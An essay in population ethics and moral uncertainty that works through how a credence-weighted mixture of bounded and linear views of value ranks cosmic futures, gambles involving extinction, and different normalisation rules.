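# Which choices about the cosmic future the linear view decides when it is combined with a bounded view

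## Bounded value, linear value and their weighted average

On a linear view, a civilisation a million times larger than another, and just as good in every part, is a million times more valuable. On a bounded view, extra size adds less and less value, and the total approaches a ceiling. Someone unsure which view is right can average the two, weighting each by her credence in it. We can then ask which of her decisions about the far future depend on the linear view.

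The answer bears on how people who care about the long term should spend their effort. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a week of debate on whether reducing the chance of extinction is better, at the margin, than raising the value of futures in which humanity survives (*Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*). The philosopher William MacAskill took part in the accompanying written discussion, the *Existential Choices Symposium*, where another contributor said the question depends partly on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a good future probably captures a very small part of the possible value, so nearly all of it would remain to be gained even if humanity survives. A good future is already close to the best one if value levels off early.

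### Measuring value with gambles

Saying that one future is half as good as another requires a scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill construct one from gambles. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed estimate of the probabilities.

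Any other future then has value q if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability q and extinction otherwise. A future worth 0.01, for example, is as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction.

The method works for any view that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual account of choice under risk. The most demanding axiom requires a view to rank every pair of prospects, and some reasonable moral views leave certain pairs incomparable. The scale also measures only how good prospects are. As Forethought points out, a person may judge a gamble better than a certainty and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it imposes a huge risk on other people.

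### The linear view and the size of the affectable universe

Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the standard example of the linear view. On this view, the value of what happens in one region of space doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The value of the best feasible future therefore depends on how many resources are available.

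In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the physical limit on how far we could reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light will only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before he rounds to reflect the uncertainty) and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The calculations below use the middle figure, 10^22 stars. This is an upper limit because it assumes travel at the speed of light. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed, so spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

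These figures rest on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, which is now in some doubt. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, combined galaxy measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument with other data and found compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. One model they examined gave a 93.8% preference for a later transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. But the apparent decay could be an effect of our location. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes in which dark energy is constant on average, and one of their 20 simulated observers still inferred values consistent with those that had suggested it was changing. The illusion is therefore possible, though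 it was rare in this small sample. A different account of dark energy could change the exponent 22 or, on some models, remove the finite limit altogether. Unless the universe collapses early, the reachable universe would still be far larger than a single solar system, which is the fact the arguments rely on.

On the linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, and a society around one star would achieve about one part in 10^22.

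### The bounded view and common-sense utopia

The appeal of the bounded view is easiest to see in a future that is very good but small. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. In the version MacAskill presented to the symposium, this society stays in the solar system and ends in about five billion years, when the Sun reaches the last phase of its life.

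MacAskill asked whether a common-sense utopia could really capture less than one part in 10^22 of all possible value. On the linear view it does, since a civilisation could be more than 10^22 times as big. Because value is defined in terms of gambles, this means that a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society across all the stars, with near-term extinction otherwise, is as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and any higher chance is better. MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

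MacAskill also considered a gamble without tiny probabilities, to address the possible objection that people have poor intuitions about them. The gamble has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the ordinary size. On the linear view, it is twice as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia of ordinary size (0.1 × 20 = 2), but choosing it still seemed wrong to him.

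Judgements like these show that intuition is not linear, but they are much weaker evidence of where the ceiling lies. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's name on the forum) report that their intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. This puts the value of common-sense utopia above 0.1. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a weaker version with a 0.1% chance of the best case, which only puts the value above 0.001. There is little support for a higher value besides MacAskill's guess, at the symposium, that a common-sense utopia would be more than halfway to the ceiling.

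MacAskill and finm, who make the argument, themselves conclude that the intuition is mistaken in the end, and at the symposium MacAskill said that views on which value diminishes are "also really problematic". A central difficulty is that, if value has a ceiling, how much it matters to help someone today can depend on how much good already exists in places and times that have nothing to do with her. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats that as absurd, and the linear view avoids it by valuing each region independently. Since each view faces a serious objection, it is reasonable to divide credence between them.

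The bounded view that matters here puts a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. If the ceiling is instead on the value of the whole universe, value is close to linear in humanity's contribution, because that contribution is such a small part of the total.

### The mixture

The credence-weighted average of the two views, called the mixture from here on, is

V = (1−p)·B + p·k·L

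where B is a future's value on the bounded view and L its value on the linear view, both on the scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1. The first part, (1−p)·B, is the bounded term. The second, p·k·L, is the linear term.

The letter p stands for credence in the linear view. Someone who thinks it 10% likely that value is linear has p = 0.1 and gives the bounded view the remaining 0.9.

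The number k is how much the gap between extinction and the best feasible future counts on the linear view, relative to the same gap on the bounded view. If k = 1,000, the gap counts a thousand times as much on the linear view. Neither view determines k, because doubling every value on a view doesn't change its rankings. In a reply under his summary with Moorhouse, MacAskill said that k = 1, which counts the two gaps equally, seems natural only because of the notation. Rival rules for setting k, called normalisations, give very different results.

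The share of potential, f, is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that a future achieves on the linear view, so L = f. It depends on quality as well as size. For example, a civilisation that occupies every reachable star but uses each a tenth as well as possible has f = 0.1. A future with a very small f need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future with a value of 10^-5 as barren or hollow, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

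The bounded view also needs a definite curve. The simplest kind of bounded view adds up all the wellbeing in a future and then passes the total through a function that always rises but never exceeds a ceiling. The illustrative function here is

B(r) = r / (r + 0.25)

where r counts solar systems' worth of flourishing and common-sense utopia is r = 1. The constant 0.25 follows from one decision, to score common-sense utopia at 0.8, the figure that Moorhouse and MacAskill use in a worked example of their own. It is an illustration and not an estimate. MacAskill's gamble on a society 20 times the size shows the curve at work: B(20) is about 0.99, a tenth of that is 0.099, and the certain common-sense utopia wins easily at 0.8.

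The two scales are connected by assuming that the best feasible future has r = 10^22, one solar system's worth of flourishing for each star, so f = r/10^22. This assumption is a simplification in two ways. First, the best uses of a star might be far better than a common-sense utopia, in which case the true f of a common-sense utopia is even smaller. Second, each moral view has its own best feasible future, but the calculations use the same one for both.

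| Future | r | Bounded value B | Share of potential f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of a common-sense utopia | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-23 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 10^-22 |
| Ten solar systems | 10 | 0.976 | 10^-21 |
| One average galaxy | 5 × 10^11 | 1 − 5 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Best feasible future | 10^22 | 1, to within 10^-22 | 1 |

Nearly all the change in B occurs within the first few dozen solar systems, and nearly all the change in f occurs after the first few million galaxies. In the enormous range between them, the bounded view is saturated, meaning that B is so close to its ceiling that further gains barely raise it, while f is still close to zero.

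The mixture's ranking of two futures depends on how much each term changes from one to the other, not on how large the terms are. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, growing from one solar system to ten adds 0.16 to the bounded term and about 10^-22 to the linear term, so the bounded view decides. Growing from one galaxy to the best feasible future adds less than 10^-12 to the bounded term and 0.1 to the linear term, so the linear view decides, even though the bounded term is still nine times as large as the linear one in the best feasible future.

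*Beyond Existential Risk* offers the hyperbolic tangent as an example of a bounded function. Scaled to give common-sense utopia the same value of 0.8, it flattens much faster than the curve used here, r/(r + 0.25). At ten solar systems, the hyperbolic tangent is within a billionth of the ceiling, while r/(r + 0.25) is still more than 2% short. The curve used here therefore gives the bounded view more influence at large scales. Where the linear term decides between two vast futures on this curve, it would decide by a wider margin on the hyperbolic tangent.

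### Survival choices and use choices

A survival choice changes the probability that civilisation lasts. A use choice is between futures that all reach cosmic scale but differ in how well their resources are used. This resembles the distinction in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) between Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. MacAskill's categories are broader, because Surviving includes avoiding humanity's permanent disempowerment as well as its extinction, and Flourishing includes every improvement to a surviving future, including an increase in size.

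His arithmetic depends heavily on the shape of value. Suppose that the chance of survival is 80% and that surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best. Making survival certain would then gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making every surviving future the best one would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. Someone with a bounded view would dispute the 10%. If the average surviving future scores 0.8, as common-sense utopia does on the illustrative curve, the two gains are equal at 0.16. If surviving futures are already close to the upper bound of value, making survival certain gains almost 0.2 and improving them gains almost nothing.

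Real choices often mix the two kinds. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates them. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with subscript b for doing nothing in particular and x for the action in question. If a catastrophic future is worth zero, the action's total effect on expected value is

(P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)

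The first part comes from the change in the odds of survival and the second from the change in what survival is worth. A pure survival choice has only the first part, and a pure use choice has only the second. The paper's example has both, with opposite signs. A strong world government would end the danger that terrorists with advanced bioweapons kill everyone, but would permanently leave civilisation less diverse and more authoritarian. The decision whether to settle other stars fits neither definition, since civilisation may last either way but only reaches cosmic scale if it settles them.

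## Two civilisations that both fill the reachable universe

The simplest use choice is between two civilisations of the same size. Suppose each would hold all 10^22 stars of the affectable universe and would certainly last. One achieves 2% of potential and the other 20%. Neither contains anything bad, such as beings who suffer.

A civilisation can end up at 2% by using every star a fiftieth as well as possible, or by using one star in fifty perfectly and getting nothing of value from the rest. Only the total matters on both the bounded view and the linear view, so each view treats these two outcomes as equally good.

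### How the bounded term drops out

The best feasible future has r = 10^22, so a civilisation at 2% of potential has r = 0.02 × 10^22 = 2 × 10^20. It contains as much flourishing as 200 billion billion common-sense utopias. The civilisation at 20% contains ten times as much.

To compare their values on the bounded view, it is easiest to look at how far each falls short of the ceiling. On the illustrative curve the shortfall is

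1 − B(r) = 0.25 / (r + 0.25)

For large r this is almost exactly 0.25/r, so ten times the flourishing leaves a tenth of the shortfall.

| | Civilisation at 2% | Civilisation at 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing r | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Shortfall on the bounded view | 1.25 × 10^-21 | 1.25 × 10^-22 | 1.125 × 10^-21 |
| Value on the linear view | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

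The two civilisations therefore differ by about 10^-21 on the bounded view and by 0.18 on the linear view. Weighting each difference as the mixture does gives

difference in V = (1−p) × 1.125 × 10^-21 + p·k × 0.18

With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the bounded term contributes about 10^-21 and the linear term contributes 0.018, about 1.8 × 10^19 times as much. The bounded term contributes more only if p·k/(1−p) is below 1.125 × 10^-21 / 0.18, or about 6 × 10^-21. That requires a credence in the linear view (p) below about 6 × 10^-21 if k = 1, or an exchange rate (k) below about 6 × 10^-20 if p = 0.1.

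People can't measure their own credences finely enough to tell 10^-20 from zero, so such a small number is more likely to come from the exchange rate. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares five normalisations, and on all of them the best outcomes are at least as good on an unbounded view as on a bounded one, so k is at least 1 in the notation used here. Forethought also mentions an argument for a much lower figure. Someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might give an unbounded view most of its influence in possible worlds where people could create far more value than we can, perhaps infinitely more. The unbounded view would then have very little influence in our world. A person who accepts this argument can't assume that the linear term is larger, even in this case.

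For any two shares of potential f₁ and f₂ in the saturated range, the same steps give a general threshold. The bounded term contributes more to the difference only if

p·k/(1−p) < 0.25 / (10^22 × f₁ × f₂)

The right-hand side grows as the shares shrink, so the bounded term is larger below a certain size. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, a small improvement adds equally to both terms when a civilisation has about 1.5 × 10^11 solar systems' worth of flourishing, roughly a third of an average galaxy. Above that size, the linear term accounts for most of any further gain. The crossover point isn't very sensitive to credence because it depends on credence only through a square root. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises it about tenfold, to three galaxies.

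Across the range that matters in this choice, the mixture is very nearly a straight line:

V ≈ (1−p) + p·k·f

The bounded view adds the same constant, 1−p, to the value of both civilisations, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Forethought explains the same effect informally. On a bounded view, a civilisation can make up for inefficiency by using more resources, or by getting things right rarely but often enough. On a linear view, each wasted star is a loss that no other star can offset. Going from 2% to 20% is therefore worth as much on the linear view as using 3.6 billion galaxies perfectly, while on the bounded view the civilisation at 2% has already made up for its waste many times over.

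### How much the shape of the curve matters

The figure of 10^-21 comes from an illustrative curve, but large changes to the inputs matter little in practice. The weaker of the intuitions about gambles supports a score of no more than 0.001 for common-sense utopia, instead of 0.8. If we use 0.001, the constant in the curve rises from 0.25 to 999, and the two civilisations differ by 4.5 × 10^-18. If spacecraft also travel at a tenth of the speed of light and reach only a thousandth as many stars, the difference rises to 4.5 × 10^-15, which is still negligible beside 0.18.

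The curve's shape has a much greater effect on the size of the bounded difference. Scaled to give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the hyperbolic tangent has a shortfall of about 2/9^r, so each additional solar system's worth of flourishing divides the remaining shortfall by nine. On the illustrative curve, dividing the shortfall by nine takes a ninefold increase in the whole civilisation. For a civilisation with 2 × 10^20 solar systems' worth of flourishing, the shortfall on the hyperbolic tangent has about 190 billion billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The difference between the two civilisations is of the same order.

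A curve can also flatten more slowly than the illustrative one. Replacing r with its square root, for example, gives B = √r/(√r + 0.25). Common-sense utopia still scores 0.8 on this curve, but a civilisation must grow a hundredfold to cut its shortfall to a tenth of what it was.

| Bounded curve | Difference between 2% and 20% | The bounded term is larger only if p·k/(1−p) is below |
|---|---|---|
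| Hyperbolic tangent | about 10^(−1.9 × 10^20) | about 10^(−1.9 × 10^20) |
| r/(r + 0.25) | 1.1 × 10^-21 | 6 × 10^-21 |
| √r/(√r + 0.25) | 1.2 × 10^-11 | 7 × 10^-11 |

With all three curves, the linear term decides the comparison at any credence a person could seriously report, unless k is extremely small. This would change only if the bounded view had a far higher ceiling or approached it far more slowly, and then the view would no longer be saturated at this scale.

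### When the two views agree anyway

The civilisation with more total wellbeing is better on the bounded view as well as the linear one, because the bounded view's curve keeps rising however close it is to the ceiling. The linear term therefore doesn't change which civilisation is better, although it accounts for nearly all of the difference in value between them.

The two views therefore rank all guaranteed futures in the same order. A person would choose 20% over 2% whether they had no credence in the linear view or were certain of it. The two views also agree on much smaller improvements, such as from 2% to 2.0001%. Choosing between two guaranteed futures therefore does not require combining the views, provided that both add up the same goods and the choice has no other consequences.

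The agreement can fail when improving the future requires a wrong. Suppose someone must break a solemn promise to move the future from 2% to 20%, and she counts this as a wrong that neither view's total includes. She puts the wrong at a billionth of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future on the bounded view. If she has no credence in the linear view, the improvement is worth about 10^-21 to her, and she should keep the promise. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the improvement is worth 0.018, which is 18 million times the size of the wrong, so she should break the promise. Her verdict changes at a credence of about 6 in a billion, much higher than the earlier threshold of 6 in 10^21, because the linear term now has to outweigh the promise as well as the bounded term.

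The loss has this effect only if it isn't already included in the total. If a civilisation uses up a million stars on the way to 20%, the 20% already includes that loss, and the two views still agree.

The views can also disagree about what is good. Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If conscious experience is all that matters, a civilisation of people with rich and varied lives might be a terrible waste of resources by comparison, but the reverse might be true if autonomy and achievement matter.

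Suppose that the linear view counts only pleasure, and puts the civilisation of rich lives at 2% and the happiness machines at 20%, while the bounded view counts only rich lives. The two views then disagree even without any risk, and which future the mixture favours depends on whether any rich lives continue alongside the happiness machines. If they continue around one star in a billion, there are still 10^13 solar systems of them. That future is within 2.5 × 10^-14 of the ceiling on the bounded view, so the mixture favours the happiness machines. If no rich lives remain, the future of happiness machines scores zero on the bounded view. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the mixture then favours the civilisation of rich lives, because its advantage of 0.9 from the bounded view outweighs the happiness machines' advantage of 0.018 from the linear view.

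### A gamble over cosmic shares

The views can disagree about risk even when they value exactly the same things. For example, a civilisation might have to choose between settling on a decent plan for its stars, which guarantees 30% of potential, and continuing an experiment with an even chance of reaching 80% or 5%. All three possible futures are vast and last equally long.

On the linear view, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, which is clearly better than the guaranteed 0.30. On the bounded view, the guarantee is better because its shortfall is 8.3 × 10^-23, while the gamble's average shortfall is about 2.7 × 10^-22 (3.1 × 10^-23 at 80% and 5 × 10^-22 at 5%). Dropping to 5% would lose more value on this view than rising to 80% would gain.

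The two views disagree about the gamble, which loses about 1.8 × 10^-22 on the bounded view and gains 0.125 on the linear view. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the gamble lowers the bounded term by 1.6 × 10^-22 and raises the linear term by 0.0125, so it is the better choice on the mixture. The guarantee would be better only if p·k/(1−p) were below about 1.5 × 10^-21. The linear term therefore changes what a person should choose, which it could not do when she was comparing 2% with 20% for certain.

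A person who is risk-neutral over shares of potential values a gamble at its average share, so she would be indifferent between this gamble and a guaranteed 42.5%. Someone who held only the bounded view would be far more cautious and would be indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed 9.4%. If her curve were the hyperbolic tangent, she would exchange the gamble for a guaranteed 5% plus about a third of one solar system's worth of flourishing. A curve that flattens quickly makes her more cautious about cosmic gambles, but it also shrinks the differences in value between outcomes, so her caution carries even less weight in the mixture.

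The mixture is almost exactly risk-neutral in this case. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the guaranteed future that is as good as the gamble falls short of 42.5% by only about 19 solar systems' worth of flourishing, out of a possible 10^22. The reason differs from the one that makes a view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe nearly linear. The bounded view here is strongly curved over the gamble's outcomes, but it values them all so close to its ceiling that the curvature has almost no effect on the mixture.

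The mixture would still favour the gamble if the bad outcome were much smaller than 5%. On the same figures, it would favour an even chance of 80% or a civilisation of twelve solar systems over a guaranteed 30%. It would favour the guarantee if the civilisation had fewer than about eleven solar systems. Gambles that include extinction differ because the bounded term could then fall by almost its whole range.

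*Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a bounded view offers a way to avoid fanaticism, the willingness to sacrifice a great deal for a tiny chance of enormous value. The mixture loses much of this protection once every outcome is saturated, because it is then nearly risk-neutral. Suppose a civilisation can be sure of filling two average galaxies to the same standard as a common-sense utopia fills its solar system. It could instead take a one in a billion chance of the best feasible future, and otherwise fill only one galaxy. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the mixture ranks the gamble higher, because the linear term gains about 10^-10, roughly 400 times what the bounded term loses.

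Many people would find that verdict hard to accept, since the gamble almost certainly halves the civilisation. But the bounded view with a low ceiling gives little reason to reject it. On that view, a galaxy of flourishing is within a trillionth of the ceiling, so the likely loss is trivial. The intuition against the gamble seems to require a different view, on which the second galaxy matters a great deal and the next billion galaxies matter much less.

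### Whether a tiny credence should decide

Someone might accept the arithmetic and still object to the result. If she thinks the linear view has only a one in a million chance of being right, it seems wrong for that view to determine what happens to 20 billion galaxies. With k = 1 it would, because even at that credence the gamble on 80% or 5% adds 1.25 × 10^-7 to the linear term and takes only 1.8 × 10^-22 from the bounded term.

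But a moral view's importance to a decision depends on more than its credence. Ross (2006) argued in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* that a person deciding which ethical theory to act on must consider both the theories' probabilities and their disparities. A theory's disparity is the gap between the value of the best option, according to that theory, and the average value of the others. With only two options, it is the difference between their values. In the choice between 2% and 20%, the disparity is 1.1 × 10^-21 on the bounded view and 0.18 on the linear view, before the exchange rate is applied.

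Ross concluded that we must reject any theory on which no action is better than any other, even if it is very probable. The bounded view comes close to being such a theory in this choice, but not in general, because it implies a very large difference in value between extinction and common-sense utopia. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, replied that the principle behind Ross's argument conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to preference cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

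The mixture avoids this problem because it doesn't set any view aside. The bounded term stays in the sum with its full credence, but it has little effect because the difference it contributes is tiny. Each future also receives a single number, so preferences cannot run in a circle. It is harder to answer MacAskill's wider argument that nihilism, and incomparability more generally, is infectious and poses a serious problem for taking expected values over moral views. If someone has some credence in a view that leaves the two civilisations incomparable, she has no number to enter for that view, however low her credence in it. The result here therefore holds for someone who divides her credence between two views that can each compare every pair of futures.

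She could avoid averaging by acting only on the view she finds most likely, which is called My Favourite Theory. If that is the bounded view, she turns down the gamble on 80% or 5%. She gives up an expected 12.5% of potential, equivalent to the perfect use of 2.5 billion galaxies, to gain 1.8 × 10^-22 on the view she favours. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object that this approach gives her no reason to learn what other theories imply, even if she finds them only slightly less likely. It also requires one correct way to count theories, because dividing the bounded view into many versions with different ceilings could make the linear view her favourite without changing how likely she thinks it is that value has a ceiling.

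The worry about tiny credences has more force when the other views have much at stake. Greaves and Ord show that when populations are large enough, averaging across views can lead to the verdict of total utilitarianism's theory of value, even if a person has arbitrarily little credence in that theory and most rival theories favour the opposite choice. They call this overpowering. In one of their cases, people on Earth make a sacrifice to pay for missions that would start new civilisations on other planets. Some readers will treat the result as a reason to reject averaging, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them.

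On a view that gives weight only to people alive now, the sacrifice in that case is equally bad however many civilisations the missions start. The total view prevails there because its stakes grow with the number of civilisations. In the choice between 2% and 20%, the linear term prevails because the stakes on the bounded view have shrunk to almost nothing.

This difference doesn't depend on how the two views are put on a common scale, because it shows up in the bounded view's own judgements about gambles. Someone who holds only the bounded view would accept at most about a one in 10^21 risk of extinction to raise a guaranteed future from 2% to 20%, so she has almost nothing to complain about if the linear view decides between them. She would have a serious complaint about losing a common-sense utopia, which is a loss of 0.8 on her view. With a credence of one in a million, the linear view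 could override that loss only if k, the exchange rate between the views, were at least 800,000, and even then only if the whole gap between extinction and the best feasible future were at stake on the linear view. A critic of tiny credences has good reason to dispute an exchange rate that high, but the linear view can decide between 2% and 20% without one.

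## A safe good future against a gamble on the best one

Suppose a civilisation has a plan that guarantees 30% of potential. It could instead start a project with an even chance of reaching 80% or causing extinction. This is the earlier gamble on 80% or 5%, except that the worse outcome is extinction instead of a vast civilisation at 5%.

On the linear view, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, so it still beats the guaranteed 0.30. But the bounded view now has a great deal to lose. A civilisation at 30% or 80% of potential is worth 1 on that view, to within 10^-22, and extinction is worth 0, so the gamble cuts the bounded value from 1 to 0.5. Any bounded curve that is saturated at cosmic scale gives the same two numbers. The mixture favours the gamble only if the linear gain of 0.10 outweighs the bounded loss of 0.5 after weighting, which requires

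p·k/(1−p) > 5

If the bad outcome is extinction and the exchange rate k is 1, someone should gamble only if their credence in the linear view (p) exceeds 0.83. This threshold falls to about 0.33 if k = 10, 0.05 if k = 100 and 0.005 if k = 1,000. Someone with p = 0.1 should gamble if k is above 45 and refuse if it is below. When the bad outcome was instead a civilisation at 5%, almost any credence and exchange rate led to the same choice.

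The exchange rate also determines how much extinction risk she should accept to move from 30% to 80%. With p = 0.1, she should accept up to about 5% if k = 1 and 56% if k = 100. Someone certain of the linear view would accept up to 62.5%.

More generally, suppose the choice is between a guaranteed share s of potential and a gamble that reaches a larger share f with probability q and otherwise ends in extinction. The mixture favours the gamble if p·k/(1−p) is greater than (1−q)/(q·f − s). If q·f is no larger than s, neither view favours the gamble. In the example, raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% lowers the threshold from 5 to 0.24, so at k = 1 a credence of about 0.19 in the linear view is enough.

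### The safety-focused and upside-focused options

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a more complicated example to show how much a decision-maker's choice can depend on the normalisation. She divides her credence equally between three utilitarian views. The first is linear in both value and disvalue. The second has a ceiling on value and a floor on disvalue, and the third has the same ceiling but no floor. She must choose between a safety-focused option, which will probably lead to common-sense utopia, and an upside-focused option, which will probably lead to the best feasible future but might lead to the worst.

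| Outcome | Linear view | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Chance if safety-focused | Chance if upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

The 0.0001 stands for any very small positive number, and the −10,000 for a very large negative one.

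If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views (k = 1), the safety-focused option scores 0.05 on the linear view and 0.77 on each of the others, for an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option scores 0.6 on the first two views but about −999 on the third, for an average of about −333. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that this normalisation strongly favours the safety-focused option and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction.

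The result depends on the dystopia. If its 10% chance is moved to extinction, the upside-focused option scores 0.70 on every view and wins by 0.70 to 0.53. It would also win, by 0.60 to 0.53, if the dystopia stayed but the decision-maker moved all her credence in the third view to the second. The original verdict therefore comes from the third view, which sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be. With the three original views, even a 1 in 19,000 chance of dystopia would be enough for the safety-focused option to win.

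Without the dystopia, both bounded views still slightly prefer safety (0.77 to 0.70), but the linear view can decide the choice for the gamble. At k = 1, this takes a credence in the linear view of only about 10%, compared with 83% in the choice between a guaranteed 30% and the gamble on 80%. The threshold is lower here because common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on the linear view, while a guaranteed 30% of potential is already a large achievement.

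### Normalisations and the exchange rate

A normalisation rule makes one difference in value equally large on every view, and each rule that Moorhouse and MacAskill compare uses a different one. In the table below, the results for the worst-to-best and worst-to-extinction rules, and all the scores, were calculated for this report from their figures. The units change from row to row, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

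| What counts as equal on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety, by a huge margin |
| Worst to best feasible future | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside, narrowly |
| Worst feasible future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Variance across possible outcomes | depends on the prior | depends on the prior | Safety, narrowly |
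| Pairwise comparison of views | 167 | 1,667 | Upside, by a wide margin |

The worst-to-best rule, a form of range normalisation, favours the upside-focused option because it shrinks the values of the view without a floor. Those values run from −10,000 to 1, so fitting them to the same scale as the other views divides them by about 10,000. The dystopia then counts for no more on this view than on the others, and the gap between extinction and the best feasible future almost vanishes. k is about 5,000 relative to this view, but still 1 relative to the view with both a ceiling and a floor.

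*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) illustrates a general weakness of range normalisation with the case of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a utilitarian view whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. The same would hold even if her credence in the absolutist view were only 0.000001%. This happens because the rule uses only the best and worst options to compare the views, and the absolutist view puts nearly every option close to one extreme or the other.

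They tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which gives every view the same spread around its average. They are guided by the principle of equal say, which holds that views with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They calculate the spread over all the options a person might ever face, because normalising over only the options on offer can make her choices cyclical.

A simple prior shows why this usually makes k greater than 1. Suppose a person initially gives a 20% chance to extinction, a 0.01% chance to the best feasible future, and the rest to common-sense utopia. The standard deviation of value is then 0.32 on the bounded view and 0.01 on the linear view, where nearly every outcome is worth about zero. Equalising them requires multiplying the linear view's values by 32, so k = 32. The civilisation with a guaranteed 30% should then gamble if p is above about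 0.14. But k is sensitive to the prior. If the best feasible future had a 1% chance, k would be about 3 and p would have to be above about 0.6.

Giving theories equal say can cause problems when choices come in sequence. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that rules which avoid direct comparisons between theories can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all credible. He includes variance normalisation among these rules.

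Pairwise comparison instead relies on questions where two views seem to agree. On both the linear view and the view without a floor, disvalue is proportional to the amount of bad things, so it is natural to say that they agree about how bad the worst feasible future is. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so it is natural to treat the difference in value between extinction and the ceiling as the same on both. Together, these steps give k = 10,000 relative to both bounded views, and the upside-focused option then scores about ten times as much as the safety-focused one.

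A person could also fix the scale with an everyday difference. Greaves and Ord do this when they compare total utilitarianism's theory of value with a view that counts only people who already exist. Both views count existing people, so Greaves and Ord assume that a given benefit to an existing person has the same value on both.

The same rule would give the linear view an enormous weight in the mixture. Near extinction, the illustrative curve rises by 4 for each solar system's worth of flourishing, while the linear view's share of potential rises by 10^-22. Equating the value of a small benefit on the two views therefore gives k = 4 × 10^22. The rule doesn't fix a single k, however, because a benefit is worth less on the bounded view when more good already exists. If common-sense utopia is already secure, the curve is 25 times flatter and k is 1.6 × 10^21. With either k, a credence in the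 linear view of a few in 10^21 would be enough for the mixture to favor risking extinction for a chance at 80%.

So where the two views agree matters more than which good is used as the measure. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make this point about total and average utilitarianism. The total view decides almost every real choice that affects population size if the two theories agree about worlds with one person, while the average view does if they agree about worlds with 10^100 people. The same is true of the mixture of bounded and linear views. Equating them on the difference between civilisations at 2% and 20% of potential would give k = 6 × 10^-21, and the linear view would then have almost no influence over whether to risk extinction.

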